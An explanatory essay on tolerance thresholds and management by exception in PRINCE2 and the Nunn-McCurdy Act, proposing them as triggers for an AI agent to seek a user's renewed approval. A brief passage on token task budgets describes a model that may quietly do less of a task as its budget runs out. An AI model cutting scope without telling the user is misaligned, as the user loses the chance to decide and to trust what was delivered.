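# Tolerance thresholds and management by exception as triggers for renewed approval

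## Baselines, tolerances and exceptions

Management by exception divides decisions between the person who approves a piece of work and the people who carry it out. The approver agrees to a plan and to how far the work may depart from it. Within that limit, the people doing the work decide for themselves, but they must ask the approver again once they expect to exceed it. PRINCE2, a project-management method that the British government developed, works this way. So does the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the US Defense Department to report to Congress when the unit cost of a weapon grows past set percentages. The same arrangement might help determine when an AI agent, software that acts on a user's behalf, needs the user's consent again after departing from a plan the user approved.

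### The parts of the device

Management by exception starts with a baseline, which is the approved figures for cost, time and scope. Scope means what the work will deliver and what it may affect along the way. According to Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, the British government's list of project terms, an approved baseline can change only through "change control", a formal procedure for amending it. Without this restriction, the people doing the work could avoid ever exceeding the baseline by quietly rewriting it.

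Government Project Delivery defines tolerance as the "agreed deviation above and below a plan's baseline without escalation", so a large enough deviation in either direction requires escalation. *Exceptions in PMI® and PRINCE2®*, a training firm's guide, gives the example of a project that must finish between month 22 and month 26, and treats a likely finish in month 20 as an exception, just as it does one in month 28. An early finish can mean that somebody left out part of the work, or that the estimate was wrong and money has been sitting idle.

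Someone then has to monitor the work by comparing actual figures with the baseline and projecting them forward to the end. The training firm gives the example of a project that has spent 90% of its budget at the halfway point. It has crossed no limit, but nobody would expect it to finish within tolerance. This forecast breach counts as an exception and is referred upward, just as an actual breach would be. If only actual breaches counted, the approver would be consulted after the money had gone, when refusing saves very little.

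The last part is re-approval, in which the approver looks at the exception and decides whether the work should continue on new figures, change or stop. This happens only when a project drifts outside its tolerances. By contrast, the decision points that project managers call gates are set in advance for significant moments in the project, and the project reaches them whether or not anything has gone wrong.

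### Taylor's exception principle

The American engineer Frederick Taylor named the idea the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1903). He described the head of a big firm, "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who initials every one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the work. Under Taylor's principle, the manager would receive only short, comparative reports, in which an assistant had already pointed out the especially good and especially bad departures from past averages or from the standards. The manager could then see the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy and on judging the important men under him.

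Taylor's exception principle falls short of a tolerance because he named no figure at which a departure becomes an exception, so the assistant had to judge. The manager read about exceptions, but the shop could carry on without a ruling. Taylor wanted to save the manager's attention, whereas a tolerance also determines who has the authority to go on spending.

Taylor did have unusually good standards. His observers timed each small element of a job with a stopwatch, and he considered a system of time study successful only if it let the observer predict how long a good man should take over almost any job in the trade. He also allowed for novelty. One specimen instruction card lists 65 minutes as the proper time for a job, but a man doing it for the first time still earns the bonus at 108 minutes, a margin of about two thirds. An exception is meaningful only if people can trust the standard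 it is measured against, and Taylor based his standards on repeated work.

### AI agents and the approval of a plan

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools, so that it can act as well as write. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works through a programming task in rounds. In each round, the model reads the whole record of the conversation, writes a response and calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the record. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text that the model reads or writes. Because the model rereads this growing record each round, the tokens it reads account for most of the cost. An agent also takes time, while the model writes and while the tools run, and it can spend money directly if its tools let it rent a server or buy a domain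 name.

The user learns the final cost only at the end, and the cost of the same task varies between runs. Bai and colleagues had eight models, all released in 2025, attempt 500 programming tasks four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. A later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), found a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, across reruns of an identical specification. It also found that reducing a full specification to a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%. Agents therefore have no close equivalent of Taylor's timed job. If a tolerance is narrower than this ordinary variation, chance alone will trigger requests for the user's approval.

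Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" in which it explores by reading files and running commands, then writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts the plan. According to Anthropic, the user can send the plan back for more work, accept it and review each edit by hand, or accept it and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", where a second model checks actions in the user's place. Accepting the plan therefore also settles how closely the user will supervise the work that follows. None of these options attaches an expected cost or duration to the plan, so there is no baseline for measuring drift in either.

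### Per-action approval, hard caps and alerts

Three other controls closely resemble a tolerance but differ in when the user hears about the work and what happens if the user does not answer.

| Control | When the user hears about it | If the user does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | On an actual or forecast breach | The work may not go past the tolerance |
| Per-action approval | Before each action | The work waits |
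| Hard cap | Once the work has stopped | The work stays stopped |
| Alert | When cost passes a threshold, or is likely to | The work goes on |

Per-action approval puts the user in the position of Taylor's manager, who initials every document. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval during the work in 15 of 21 agent products, and they note that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. Besides being tedious, approving each action separately doesn't account for the total. A user who approves forty steps at sixty cents each spends $24 without ever being asked to approve that amount.

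There is some evidence that people treat the two kinds of question differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and they are weaker evidence than they look. Most single actions are probably harmless, so users may be right to approve nearly all of them, and rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a revision. Still, a question about a whole plan seems much more likely to get a considered answer. A question about an exception is more like a question about a plan than one about a single action, although Anthropic's figures do not cover exceptions.

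A hard cap stops a run without asking anyone whether to continue. *Budget*, a page in the software company Docker's documentation, describes one for agents. The user sets a maximum in dollars, tokens or working time, and the run stops when it crosses any of them. The software doesn't offer to continue, and the user has to edit the configuration file to raise the limit. It checks the limit only between turns, so a run can overshoot a little. Docker's sample message reports a stop at $0.0312 against a limit of $0.0300. A hard cap is useful because it works while the user is asleep, but it takes no account of how close the work is to done, so it stops a run that needs another thirty cents to finish as well as one that is going in circles.

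Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a softer version for cloud services. When estimated spending passes the cap, Google pauses new use of the service until the next month begins or somebody lifts the cap manually. Lifting the cap might count as re-approval, but the cap will not trigger again that month unless the user also sets a higher amount, so the user can agree to continue without agreeing to a new limit. Re-approval after an exception ought to set new figures so that the threshold can trigger again.

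A budget alert reports spending but doesn't require a decision. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that ordinary budgets compare actual with planned cost and send emails as spending passes chosen thresholds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sends notices when it forecasts that costs will exceed a threshold. These resemble a tolerance in using a forecast, but they still don't require a decision. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes a closer equivalent, which lets a customer arrange for a restriction on the account to take effect past a threshold, either automatically or after manual approval. In the manual version, however, the customer approves the restriction rather than further spending. If the customer doesn't respond, spending continues, whereas an unanswered exception leaves the work without authority to go further.

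A related mechanism exists only for AI. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains how a developer can give the model a number of tokens for a task, which the model sees as a running countdown. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model is meant to pace itself and finish in an orderly way as the budget runs down. This is useful, but the model may finish by doing less of the task, which turns a cost overrun into a shortfall in scope without giving the user a say.

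### Counting cost, time and scope

Cost and time are easy to monitor because the software already counts them. Anthropic specifies that every run on its toolkit for building agents ends with a message that includes the token usage and cost. Docker's software shows both during a run.

The approver still has to decide what counts toward the limit. Microsoft points out that a run may involve retries, helper agents and a hand-off to another service, and that many cost controls track requests separately without linking them to the same run. In Docker's scheme, all the agents that share a budget draw on the same total, since otherwise a run could multiply its allowance by starting more helpers. Models without a listed price add nothing to Docker's running cost, so a dollar limit does not restrict their use. The approver also has to decide how to measure time. Docker counts the time agents spend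 working and excludes the time a session sits idle, which is fair to the agent but of little help to a user with a deadline.

Tokens are the least obvious case. In a small example from Anthropic, an agent makes three requests, and its task budget counts each piece of text once, for a total of 19,000 tokens. But the agent's software resends the earlier text with every request, sending about 20,800 tokens in all, and the model generates another 15,000. Adding up the input and output of each request, as Docker's token limit does, gives nearly 36,000 tokens for the same work. Someone who sets the baseline with one count and monitors with the other will see a breach even though nothing has gone wrong.

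Scope is harder, since much of it depends on meaning. Wang and colleagues contrast two ways of limiting what an agent may read. If the agent may read only inside one project folder, a machine can check every file instantly and with certainty. But whether opening the computer's list of user accounts is "relevant to fixing the web app bug" depends on things the user never wrote down. Scope can be made countable by asking questions of the first kind instead, such as how many files the agent changed outside a named folder, how many people it contacted who were not on a list, and how many systems it used beyond those in the plan. Some products already set limits that can be checked this way. Wang and colleagues found limits on folders, networks or services in 16 of the 21 products they examined. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit without asking only inside the working folder and any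 others the user has added. It also checks for links, to catch files that appear to be in the folder but are actually elsewhere.

Such counts are proxies that can miss serious damage and flag harmless changes. The Claude Code mode just mentioned also lets the agent delete most files in the folder without a prompt, so an agent could wreck the folder's contents and still score zero on files changed outside it. Correcting one harmless typo in a file outside the folder would score one. It helps to also count what the work should deliver, such as pages that load or tests that pass. Percentages also suit scope badly. A 10% cost overrun is a nuisance, but a single email to the wrong person may do all the harm, so the natural tolerance for such counts is often zero.

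### A small website

Suppose a user wants an agent to move a small website to a new hosting company. The user approves the agent's plan, which sets a baseline of $20, two hours and changes to the files in one folder. The user also sets a tolerance of 25% on cost and 50% on time, so the agent may spend up to $25 and take up to three hours without new approval. The tolerance for changes to files outside the folder is zero, so changing even one of them needs the user's consent.

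## How PRINCE2 handles a forecast breach of tolerance

Suppose the agent moving the website has spent $13 of its $25 limit and is halfway through the job. At this rate, the move will cost $26. PRINCE2 gives project managers a fixed procedure for handling forecast overruns like this on a larger scale, from the first warning to a new decision by the approver.

### Who sets which tolerance

PRINCE2 7, the current edition, divides a project into stages and each stage into work packages. The approver authorizes the stages one at a time, and teams carry out the work packages. PeopleCert's *The PRINCE2 Foundation Examination Sample Paper 1 Answers and Rationales* (2023), which quotes the official manual, describes four levels of management. The top level, the "business layer", is the organization that commissioned the project. It sits outside the project and sets tolerances for the whole project.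 The project board, whose members represent the business, the future users and the suppliers, sets tolerances for each stage. The project manager runs the stage from day to day and, according to the training firm Knowledge Train's *Exception management in PRINCE2*, sets tolerances for the teams.

According to PeopleCert's *PRINCE2 7 Practitioner Sample Paper 2 Answers and Rationales*, the project manager and team manager agree on a work package's scope tolerance before the team takes on the work, and they should check that the requirements are achievable.

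Training material sometimes differs from PeopleCert on who sets a project's overall tolerances. In ILX's *Understanding tolerances in PRINCE2 Project Management* (2025), the project board agrees them, whereas PeopleCert gives that job to the business layer. The difference matters because a board that set its own limits could also raise them, and so would not have to explain an overrun to anyone.

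Tolerances can apply to seven targets. Knowledge Train gives an example of each:

| Target | Example of a tolerance |
|---|---|
| Time | A stage may end up to two weeks away from its planned date |
| Cost | Spending may differ from the budget by 5% either way |
| Quality | Software must meet 98–100% of its specified functions |
| Scope | All essential features, with 20% flexibility on optional ones |
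| Benefits | Extra income from a sales project may differ from the forecast by 2% |
| Risk | All threats together must cost less than 10% of the budget, and no single threat more than 5% |
| Sustainability | Carbon emissions may differ from the target by 5% |

The seventh edition added sustainability to the list in September 2023, according to Knowledge Train's *What are the six types of tolerances in the PRINCE2 methodology?* The percentages are only examples. Each organization chooses its own, whereas Congress set the Nunn-McCurdy Act's percentages in law.

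### Why a forecast is enough

For example, a stage has a budget of £100,000 and a cost tolerance of plus 10%, so it may cost up to £110,000. The team has spent £60,000 and done half the work. If the second half costs as much as the first, the stage will cost £120,000, which is £10,000 over the limit. The project manager must therefore raise an exception now, even though £40,000 of the budget is unspent.

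At this point the board can still avoid spending another £60,000 by stopping the stage. If it heard nothing until spending reached £110,000, the work would be about 92% complete and stopping would save only £10,000. Most boards would then pay to finish, even if they would have rejected the project had they known its true cost.

The manual, as quoted by PeopleCert, defines an exception as "a situation where it can be forecast that there will be a deviation" beyond tolerance. PeopleCert also quotes its statement that a stage forecast to go outside its tolerances "no longer has the approval of the project board". In the example, the approval lapses while actual spending is still £50,000 below the limit. Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report* applies the same trigger to the university's own projects.

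Some tolerances would hardly work without forecasts. Many of a project's benefits arrive after it has closed, and the project team only plans the later reviews that will measure them, so a breach of the benefits tolerance during the project is usually a forecast. Similarly, a risk tolerance limits the possible cost of events that have not happened.

The drawback is that this forecast depends on someone's judgment that half the work is done. If the team is really 55% of the way through, the same arithmetic gives a final cost of about £109,000 and there is no exception. The cause of the overspend matters too. If a single mishap cost £10,000 and the second half costs £50,000 as planned, the stage will finish at £110,000, exactly on the limit. An experienced project manager may be able to tell these cases apart, but experiments are needed to find out whether an AI agent can.

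The project manager may also have reasons to keep a bad forecast quiet. PRINCE2 has two safeguards against this. One is regular reporting, from team managers to the project manager and from the project manager to the board, whether or not anything has gone wrong. PeopleCert suggests more frequent reports when the project manager is inexperienced. The other is "project assurance", a check that board members carry out themselves or delegate, though not to the project manager or anyone on the project team. Whoever does the checking probably still relies on the team for most of the figures.

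### From a team's warning to an exception report

A team manager is often the first to see trouble. If they expect to exceed the tolerance for a work package, they raise an issue with the project manager, who records it and looks for a remedy. If the project manager can solve the problem within the stage's tolerances, they do not escalate it to the board. According to one of PeopleCert's exam answers, a project manager was wrong to send the board an exception report when the stage was still within tolerance. A team can therefore be well over its own limit without the board hearing of an exception.

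PRINCE2 handles requests for extra features differently. According to PeopleCert, their cost must come from a budget set aside for changes or from additional funding by the customer. This keeps the tolerance available for estimates that turn out wrong. Without this rule, a project manager could spend the whole 10% on extras and have no margin left for an ordinary delay.

When the stage's own tolerance is at risk, the project manager writes an exception report for the board. The report explains what will happen to the project and the business if nobody deals with the deviation, and which of the available options the project manager recommends and why. The 2009 template in *Prince2 Exception Report Mindmap* also has headings for the cause and for lessons. Knowledge Train's *PRINCE2 glossary* adds the effect of the recommendation. In the worked example, the section on the cause would probably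 be the most useful to the board, because it would help them judge whether the £120,000 forecast is realistic.

The PRINCE2 wiki's *Exception report* says that the project manager should draw on the current plan, the issue and risk registers, and recent progress reports. In urgent cases, the project manager can tell the board in person or by phone, then follow up in writing. The wiki also advises asking the board in advance how it wants to hear about emergencies, and politely reminding the project executive, the board member accountable for the project, if a decision is late. This advice points to a weakness in the process, because the stage loses its approval as soon as the forecast exceeds tolerance, but its staff and suppliers still cost money while the board decides.

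### The board's options and the exception plan

The board does not have to accept the recommendation. *PRINCE2 2009*, Project Management Basics' guide to an earlier edition, lists several options: remove the cause of the deviation, accept the deviation and adjust the tolerance, ask for more time, reject the recommendations, or request an exception plan. PeopleCert gives a similar list for proposals to change a baseline under PRINCE2 7: approve, reject, ask for more information, or request an exception plan. The board can also close the project early, for instance because the business case no longer holds. The project manager must then close it in an orderly way and save anything worth keeping.

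In the example, the board cannot recover the £60,000 already spent, so it should compare the £60,000 still to be spent with what the finished stage would be worth. If the board wants to continue at the higher cost, it could raise the tolerance to 20% and leave the budget at £100,000, or it could ask for an exception plan with a budget of £120,000. Both options allow the same expected spending, but the stage would be recorded as 20% over budget with the wider tolerance and as on budget under the new plan.

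An exception plan replaces the current plan only after the board has requested and approved it. According to Knowledge Train, an exception plan for a stage covers the rest of that stage. The board reviews it at an "exception assessment", which is much like the review at the end of a normal stage. Approval marks a new stage boundary, and the project manager updates the overall project plan with the costs so far and the new forecast. The board can also ask for a full report on the work already done, which PeopleCert treats as optional.

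Approving the plan amounts to rebaselining, since the team now measures deviation from £120,000. If the board also grants a fresh tolerance of 10%, the stage can reach £132,000 before another exception, which is 32% above the original budget. The original baseline survives because PRINCE2 7 calls for an archive of superseded versions, and at the end of the project the project manager reviews the original intent alongside the approved changes. This helps people learn from the project afterwards, but the tolerance for the whole project has to stop a stage from creeping upward through a series of new plans.

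### When the board must refer upward

Suppose the stage belongs to a project with a total budget of £500,000 and a tolerance of plus 5%, which sets the limit at £525,000. If every other stage is on budget, the £20,000 overrun brings the project forecast to £520,000 and the board may approve it. But if an earlier stage ran £10,000 over, the forecast is £530,000 and the board can no longer approve the overrun, even though it is the same size. The project tolerance accounts for the combined overruns of separate stages, which approvals of one stage at a time could miss.

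According to Project Management Basics, the board then loses its authority over the project and has to ask the managers above it for a decision. That rule comes from the guide to the 2009 edition, but the PRINCE2 7 definition of an exception also covers tolerances agreed between the board and the business layer. The board may ask the project manager for an exception plan at this level too. If approved, the exception plan replaces the plan for the whole project.

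Some decisions are escalated for reasons other than a forecast breach of tolerance. One PeopleCert exam question involves an offer of money to a fictional organization called NowByou. Accepting it would affect the whole organization, so NowByou's senior team has to make the decision, after hearing of the offer through the project board. Someone has to recognize that the consequences reach beyond the project, because a percentage tolerance would not reveal this.

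### What PRINCE2 users say about it

Most of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from asking people who use PRINCE2. In 2010, Richard Sargeant and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology completed *Creating Value in Project Management using PRINCE2*. APM Group, the Office of Government Commerce and TSO sponsored the study (PR Newswire, 2010). All three had an interest in the result, since APM Group accredited PRINCE2 training, the Office of Government Commerce owned the method and TSO published its manuals.

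According to APM Group's *International Research Confirms PRINCE2 Framework and PRINCE2 Advantages Underpin Project Success*, the researchers approached over 500 project managers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Participants brainstormed statements about project management and sorted them into groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by how strongly participants agreed with them. Participants strongly agreed that PRINCE2 was robust and comprehensive, but they complained of weak support from stakeholders and said that organizations often delegated to staff with no authority to make decisions.

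That last complaint matters for the exception procedure. A project manager can forecast accurately and write an excellent report, but if the person who receives it has no authority to approve the extra money, the project waits. *PRINCE2, a method in the making* (2011), another summary of the study, describes poor performance by sponsors and boards as the dominant problem. The researchers concluded that the problems were organizational and not the fault of the method. This seems a little generous to PRINCE2, which depends on a board that can decide. The participants were also practitioners and project managers, who may notice a board's failings more readily than their own. Neither summary gives figures on how wide tolerances were or how often boards received exception reports.

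For *How effective are project management methodologies (PMMs)?*, Wells (2012) interviewed 48 practitioners for 90 to 120 minutes each, in four case studies of information technology projects. Thirteen of the interviews concerned PRINCE2, which those interviewees described as an exception-based method that needs "very little management interaction". This could mean that delegation works or that boards pay too little attention. Across all four cases, Wells found a gap between the benefits that organizations intended their methods to bring and those that project managers reported. The expertise and attitudes of the people involved also affected how much a method helped.

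Self-reports like these cannot show that tolerances improve results. People who have trained in a method and built careers on it may credit it with successes that had other causes. Even an accurate report that a PRINCE2 project went well would not show how it would have gone without tolerances, or whether some other part of the method caused the success. Researchers would need to compare the costs and outcomes of similar projects run with and without tolerances, or with tolerances of different widths. Wells found fewer than five earlier studies that examined project-management methods at all.

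McGrath and Whitty (2020) examined 17 features of PRINCE2 in *The suitability of PRINCE2 for engineering infrastructure*, after several experienced practitioners told them that the method did not suit infrastructure. They found that 15 of the features would cause difficulty in such projects, including the board model, which in their view assigns accountability to the wrong people. They argue from definitions rather than project outcomes, so their paper gives a reason to doubt that the procedure suits every field but doesn't measure the harm.

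The consultant Portman (2020) describes a large organization that began setting up a shared service center for business units in several countries without clear tolerances. Within a few months the project seemed to be off track. The project manager did not know which decisions he could make, so he referred every issue upward. Portman quotes an estimate from the Standish Group, a research firm, that projects generate one decision for every $1,000 of labor. At that rate, $100,000 of labor would produce a hundred decisions, far too many for a board that meets occasionally. Portman arranged a workshop to agree on the range within which the project manager could decide alone, but does not report whether the project then recovered.

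## The Nunn-McCurdy Act and its record of cost breaches

The Nunn-McCurdy Act sets thresholds for cost growth in the US Defense Department's major weapon programs. Auditors have counted breaches of these thresholds back to 1997, whereas there are few figures on how often PRINCE2 projects go outside their tolerances.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, the law dates from the early Reagan years, when the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other prominent weapons rose sharply. Senator Sam Nunn proposed a one-year reporting rule in 1981, and Representative David McCurdy followed with a permanent one in 1982. Supporters expected bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a program was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was less hopeful and compared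 the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

### Two unit costs and four percentages

The Act limits the cost of each unit rather than the total cost, so that a larger order doesn't count as an overrun. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* use two measures. The program acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and military construction, divided by the number of units. The procurement unit cost is the cost of buying the units alone, divided by the same number. The department calculates both in constant dollars, so general inflation doesn't count as growth.

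A program is in breach as soon as either unit cost has risen by any of these percentages:

| | Over the current baseline | Over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

A critical breach occurs when unit cost rises 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original, whichever limit is lower. If an aircraft's original baseline is $100 million per unit, the critical limit is $125 million until the department rebaselines the program. A new baseline of $110 million would raise the limit to $137.5 million, and one of $120 million would raise it to $150 million, where the two limits are equal. With a new baseline of $140 million, the 25% limit would be $175 million, but the 50% limit would still produce a critical breach at $150 million. Rebaselining can therefore raise the critical limit by at most $25 million.

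As in PRINCE2, most breaches are forecast breaches. The unit cost covers the whole planned program, including units not yet built, so it can reach a limit long before the department has spent the money. Unlike PRINCE2, the Act sets no lower limit on unit cost, and delay alone is not a breach. It also applies only to the largest programs. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, puts the threshold at more than $1 billion for research and development or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in fiscal 2024 dollars.

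### What a breach sets in motion

Each quarter, the program manager sends a unit cost report to the official in charge of acquisition for the Army, Navy or Air Force. A manager who has reasonable cause to believe between quarters that a breach has occurred must report it immediately. The official then decides whether the program has reached a threshold. If the secretary of that service agrees that it has, the U.S. Code's *Unit Cost Reports* section gives the secretary 45 days to notify Congress, counted from the end of the quarter or, for a report made between quarters, from the date of that report.

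Congress also receives a longer report giving the reasons for the increase, the steps to control further growth, and the names of the officers responsible for managing the program. If Congress doesn't receive it, the department may not commit money to a major contract under the program. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* keeps the freeze in place until Congress has had the report for 30 days of continuous session.

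For a significant breach, nothing more has to happen. After a critical breach, the defense secretary must find the root causes and estimate what it would cost to finish the program as planned, to finish it with reduced requirements, or to buy a reasonable alternative. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must then terminate the program unless, within 60 days of the report's due date, he or she certifies to Congress that:

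- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the department's director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
- the program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management structure is adequate to control costs.

If the secretary does nothing, the program ends, so silence counts as refusal here too.

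A secretary who certifies a program must also restructure it to address the root causes of the cost growth and withdraw its most recent milestone approval. Milestones are approval points in the weapon-buying process. Milestone B allows full development to begin, and Milestone C allows production. The program then needs a new approval before officials can sign new contracts or extend old ones, except for contract actions that the approving official considers necessary to avoid waste during the restructuring.

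### How rebaselining hid cost growth

For more than two decades, the Act measured growth only from the latest baseline. A unit cost that started at $100 million and rose 14% five times, with a new baseline after every rise, would grow to $193 million even though no single rise reached 15%.

Congress closed this loophole in the fiscal 2006 defense act, which added the original baseline as a second reference point. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) shows 17 breaches in the department's reports for 2005, which were released in April 2006, after the change. Thirteen of them were against the original baseline. According to the Congressional Research Service, 11 programs that had not been in breach under the old rule now had significant breaches. Most of the increase therefore came from counting cost growth that had already happened.

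In 2008 the department also changed its own policy so that managers could revise the current baseline only at a milestone, after a major restructuring with full funding, or when something outside the program manager's control had caused the deviation. An AI agent whose user keeps approving small extensions could drift in the same way, and a limit tied to the original baseline could catch the drift.

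The remedy has a gap, because the department can revise the original baseline as well after a critical breach. If the aircraft in the example breaches at $150 million and that figure becomes its new baseline, its next critical breach comes at $187.5 million. The cost can still climb in steps, but the defense secretary has to justify the program to Congress at each one.

Defense secretaries had been certifying programs since the 1980s, but the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 made termination the default after a critical breach. It also required the department to withdraw the milestone approval of any program that continued and to explain the root cause of the breach. Lawmakers were concerned that programs with chronic overruns kept going and that nobody was telling Congress why costs had grown.

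### When a smaller order looks like an overrun

Because the Act measures cost per unit, a program can breach its threshold without overspending if the department cuts its order. Suppose a program has $1 billion of development costs and plans to buy 100 units at $10 million each. The total is $2 billion, or $20 million per unit. If the department cuts the order to 50 units, the total falls to $1.5 billion, but the unit cost rises to $30 million because fewer units share the development cost. That 50% increase is a critical breach, even though the procurement unit cost stays at $10 million.

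Something similar happened to Excalibur, an artillery shell. The Army cut its planned purchase from 30,000 shells to 6,264 after reviewing how many it needed. GAO reports that the unit cost rose by nearly 200% while the total cost of the program fell by 36%, to $1.6 billion. The effect was milder for the Small Diameter Bomb, whose order the department almost halved. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the program acquisition unit cost rose by 17%, enough for a significant breach.

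A larger order can hide an overrun. If the department in the example doubles its order to 200 units, the unit cost drops to $15 million. Development costs could then rise from $1 billion to almost $2.6 billion before the unit cost reached the $23 million threshold for a significant breach. The procurement unit cost would not show the overrun either, because it excludes development.

In the fiscal 2012 defense act, Congress made an exception for programs like Excalibur. Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, a program can keep its milestone approval if its unit cost would have grown by less than 5% over the current baseline and less than 10% over the original without the change in quantity. The change must not have been a response to rising costs, delays or trouble meeting requirements. The secretary must also determine that the process would cost more than it is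 worth.

The condition about causes matters because the military often cuts an order when a weapon becomes too expensive. The Navy reduced its DDG-1000 destroyers from ten to three, and the department told Congress that this reduction, rather than poor performance, had caused the breach. The root-cause analysis found that the program had also been trying to incorporate ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. The Army's Apache Block III helicopter program likewise blamed its breach on adding 56 newly built aircraft to a plan for upgrading old ones. The department's cost office estimated that the program would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

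Managers can also choose a quantity that keeps a program under the threshold. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut one purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58, in the program manager's words, "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". Cutting an order usually raises the average unit cost, and lowers it only when the units removed cost more than the average.

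GAO suggested watching research and development costs separately, because they don't depend on how many units the military buys. In 2009, it applied the Act's percentage limits on growth over the original estimate to those costs and found 13 programs that would have breached but had not under the existing rule.

Whether cost growth counts as a breach also depends on how the department groups units into programs. By 2016, the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9% and 24.0%. If each ship had been its own program, either increase would have been a significant breach when measured against the current baseline, but the ships belonged to a larger program that had not breached.

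### The record since 1997

From 1997 to 2009, GAO counted 74 breaches, 39 critical and 35 significant. They involved 47 of the 134 major programs in that period, or about a third. Eighteen of the 47 breached more than once, and the Space Based Infrared System High, a satellite program, did so four times. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives a lower rate for the following decade:

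| Period | Critical | Significant | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 39 | 35 | 74 | 5.7 |
| Ten years from 2012 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 2.4 |

The number of breaches varies unevenly from year to year, partly for reasons that have little to do with how well programs were managed. There were none in 2000 and 11 in 2001, when a new administration took office. According to the department, several programs breached that year because the new managers decided to budget for higher, independent cost estimates. Their predecessors had used lower estimates, which delayed the reporting of cost growth.

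Programs usually gave several causes for a breach. Of the 74 breaches, 50 involved engineering or design problems, 44 schedule problems, 41 changes in quantity and 38 revised estimates. The revised estimates suggest that many baselines were too low. GAO found in 2008 that programs often underestimated development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40%. The first estimate for one Army communications system relied on the mistaken assumption that the Army could use commercial radios, and development costs ended up nearly 160% higher. Exceeding a tolerance of 25% or even 50% does not show whether the cause was bad management or a bad estimate, although the root-cause analysis may.

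By 2009, GAO had identified only two programs that failed to win certification, the Navy Area Theater Ballistic Missile Defense program and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. The helicopter was the only one of the 18 programs with repeated breaches to fail. The department cancelled several other programs after breaches, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason.

### Why breaches became less common

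The annual rate fell by more than half between the two periods, but the timing of the 2009 reform, which came between them, is only weak evidence that it caused the drop. The earlier period includes the 13 breaches in the 2005 reports that were measured against the original baseline, and many of these reflected older cost growth. Without all 13, the earlier average would fall from 5.7 to 4.7 a year, still about twice the later average.

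In 2016, the Congressional Research Service listed other possible explanations for lower cost growth: tighter budgets, fewer new programs, the cancellation of troubled ones, better cost estimates and unusually stable leadership in the acquisition office. It noted that few analysts credited the Nunn-McCurdy Act itself. Some of these explanations overlap with the 2009 reform act, which was also meant to improve cost estimating. But better estimates can reduce breaches without making any weapon cheaper. A program that ends at $140 million is in breach if its baseline was $100 million, but not if its baseline was a more realistic $130 million.

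The Act has no good comparison group because it covers every major program at once, and smaller programs differ in more than their exemption. A fair test would need similar programs under different rules, or at least breach rates adjusted for each program's age, type and stage of production. Annual breach counts don't even adjust for the number of programs that could have breached.

Exemptions make the fall in breaches harder to interpret. "Middle tier" programs, which are supposed to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years, are exempt whatever they cost. The military has used this route more in recent years, which may help explain the fall. In 2026, GAO examined 23 of the most expensive middle tier programs, some of which might have breached had the Act applied. They made up more than a fifth of the programs GAO reviewed, though their planned spending was a small share of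 the total, at least $49 billion out of $2.4 trillion. Highly sensitive classified programs probably do not explain the fall, because they were exempt in both periods. Congress brought them under similar reporting rules only in December 2024.

Weapon costs can keep growing even when there are few breaches. Among 72 major programs with cost data, 46 reported increases totaling $122 billion over the year before GAO's 2026 assessment, while 16 reported decreases totaling $47 billion. These are changes in total cost, so they reflect changes in quantity as well as price, and many of the increases would be too small to cause a breach.

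### The Sentinel missile

The US Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile about 50 years old, with the LGM-35A Sentinel. The program also includes replacing more than 600 facilities in five states, including silos and command bunkers. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach in January 2024. POGO, a watchdog group, puts the program's cost growth at 81%. The defense secretary nevertheless certified the program.

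The department then withdrew Milestone B approval, as the Act requires. It also rescinded the related baselines, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). The Air Force had estimated the cost at $141 billion or more, but the actual cost remained uncertain. In February 2026, GAO reported that the first flight was planned for March 2028, about four years later than originally estimated. Losey reported the same month, in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), that officials expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year.

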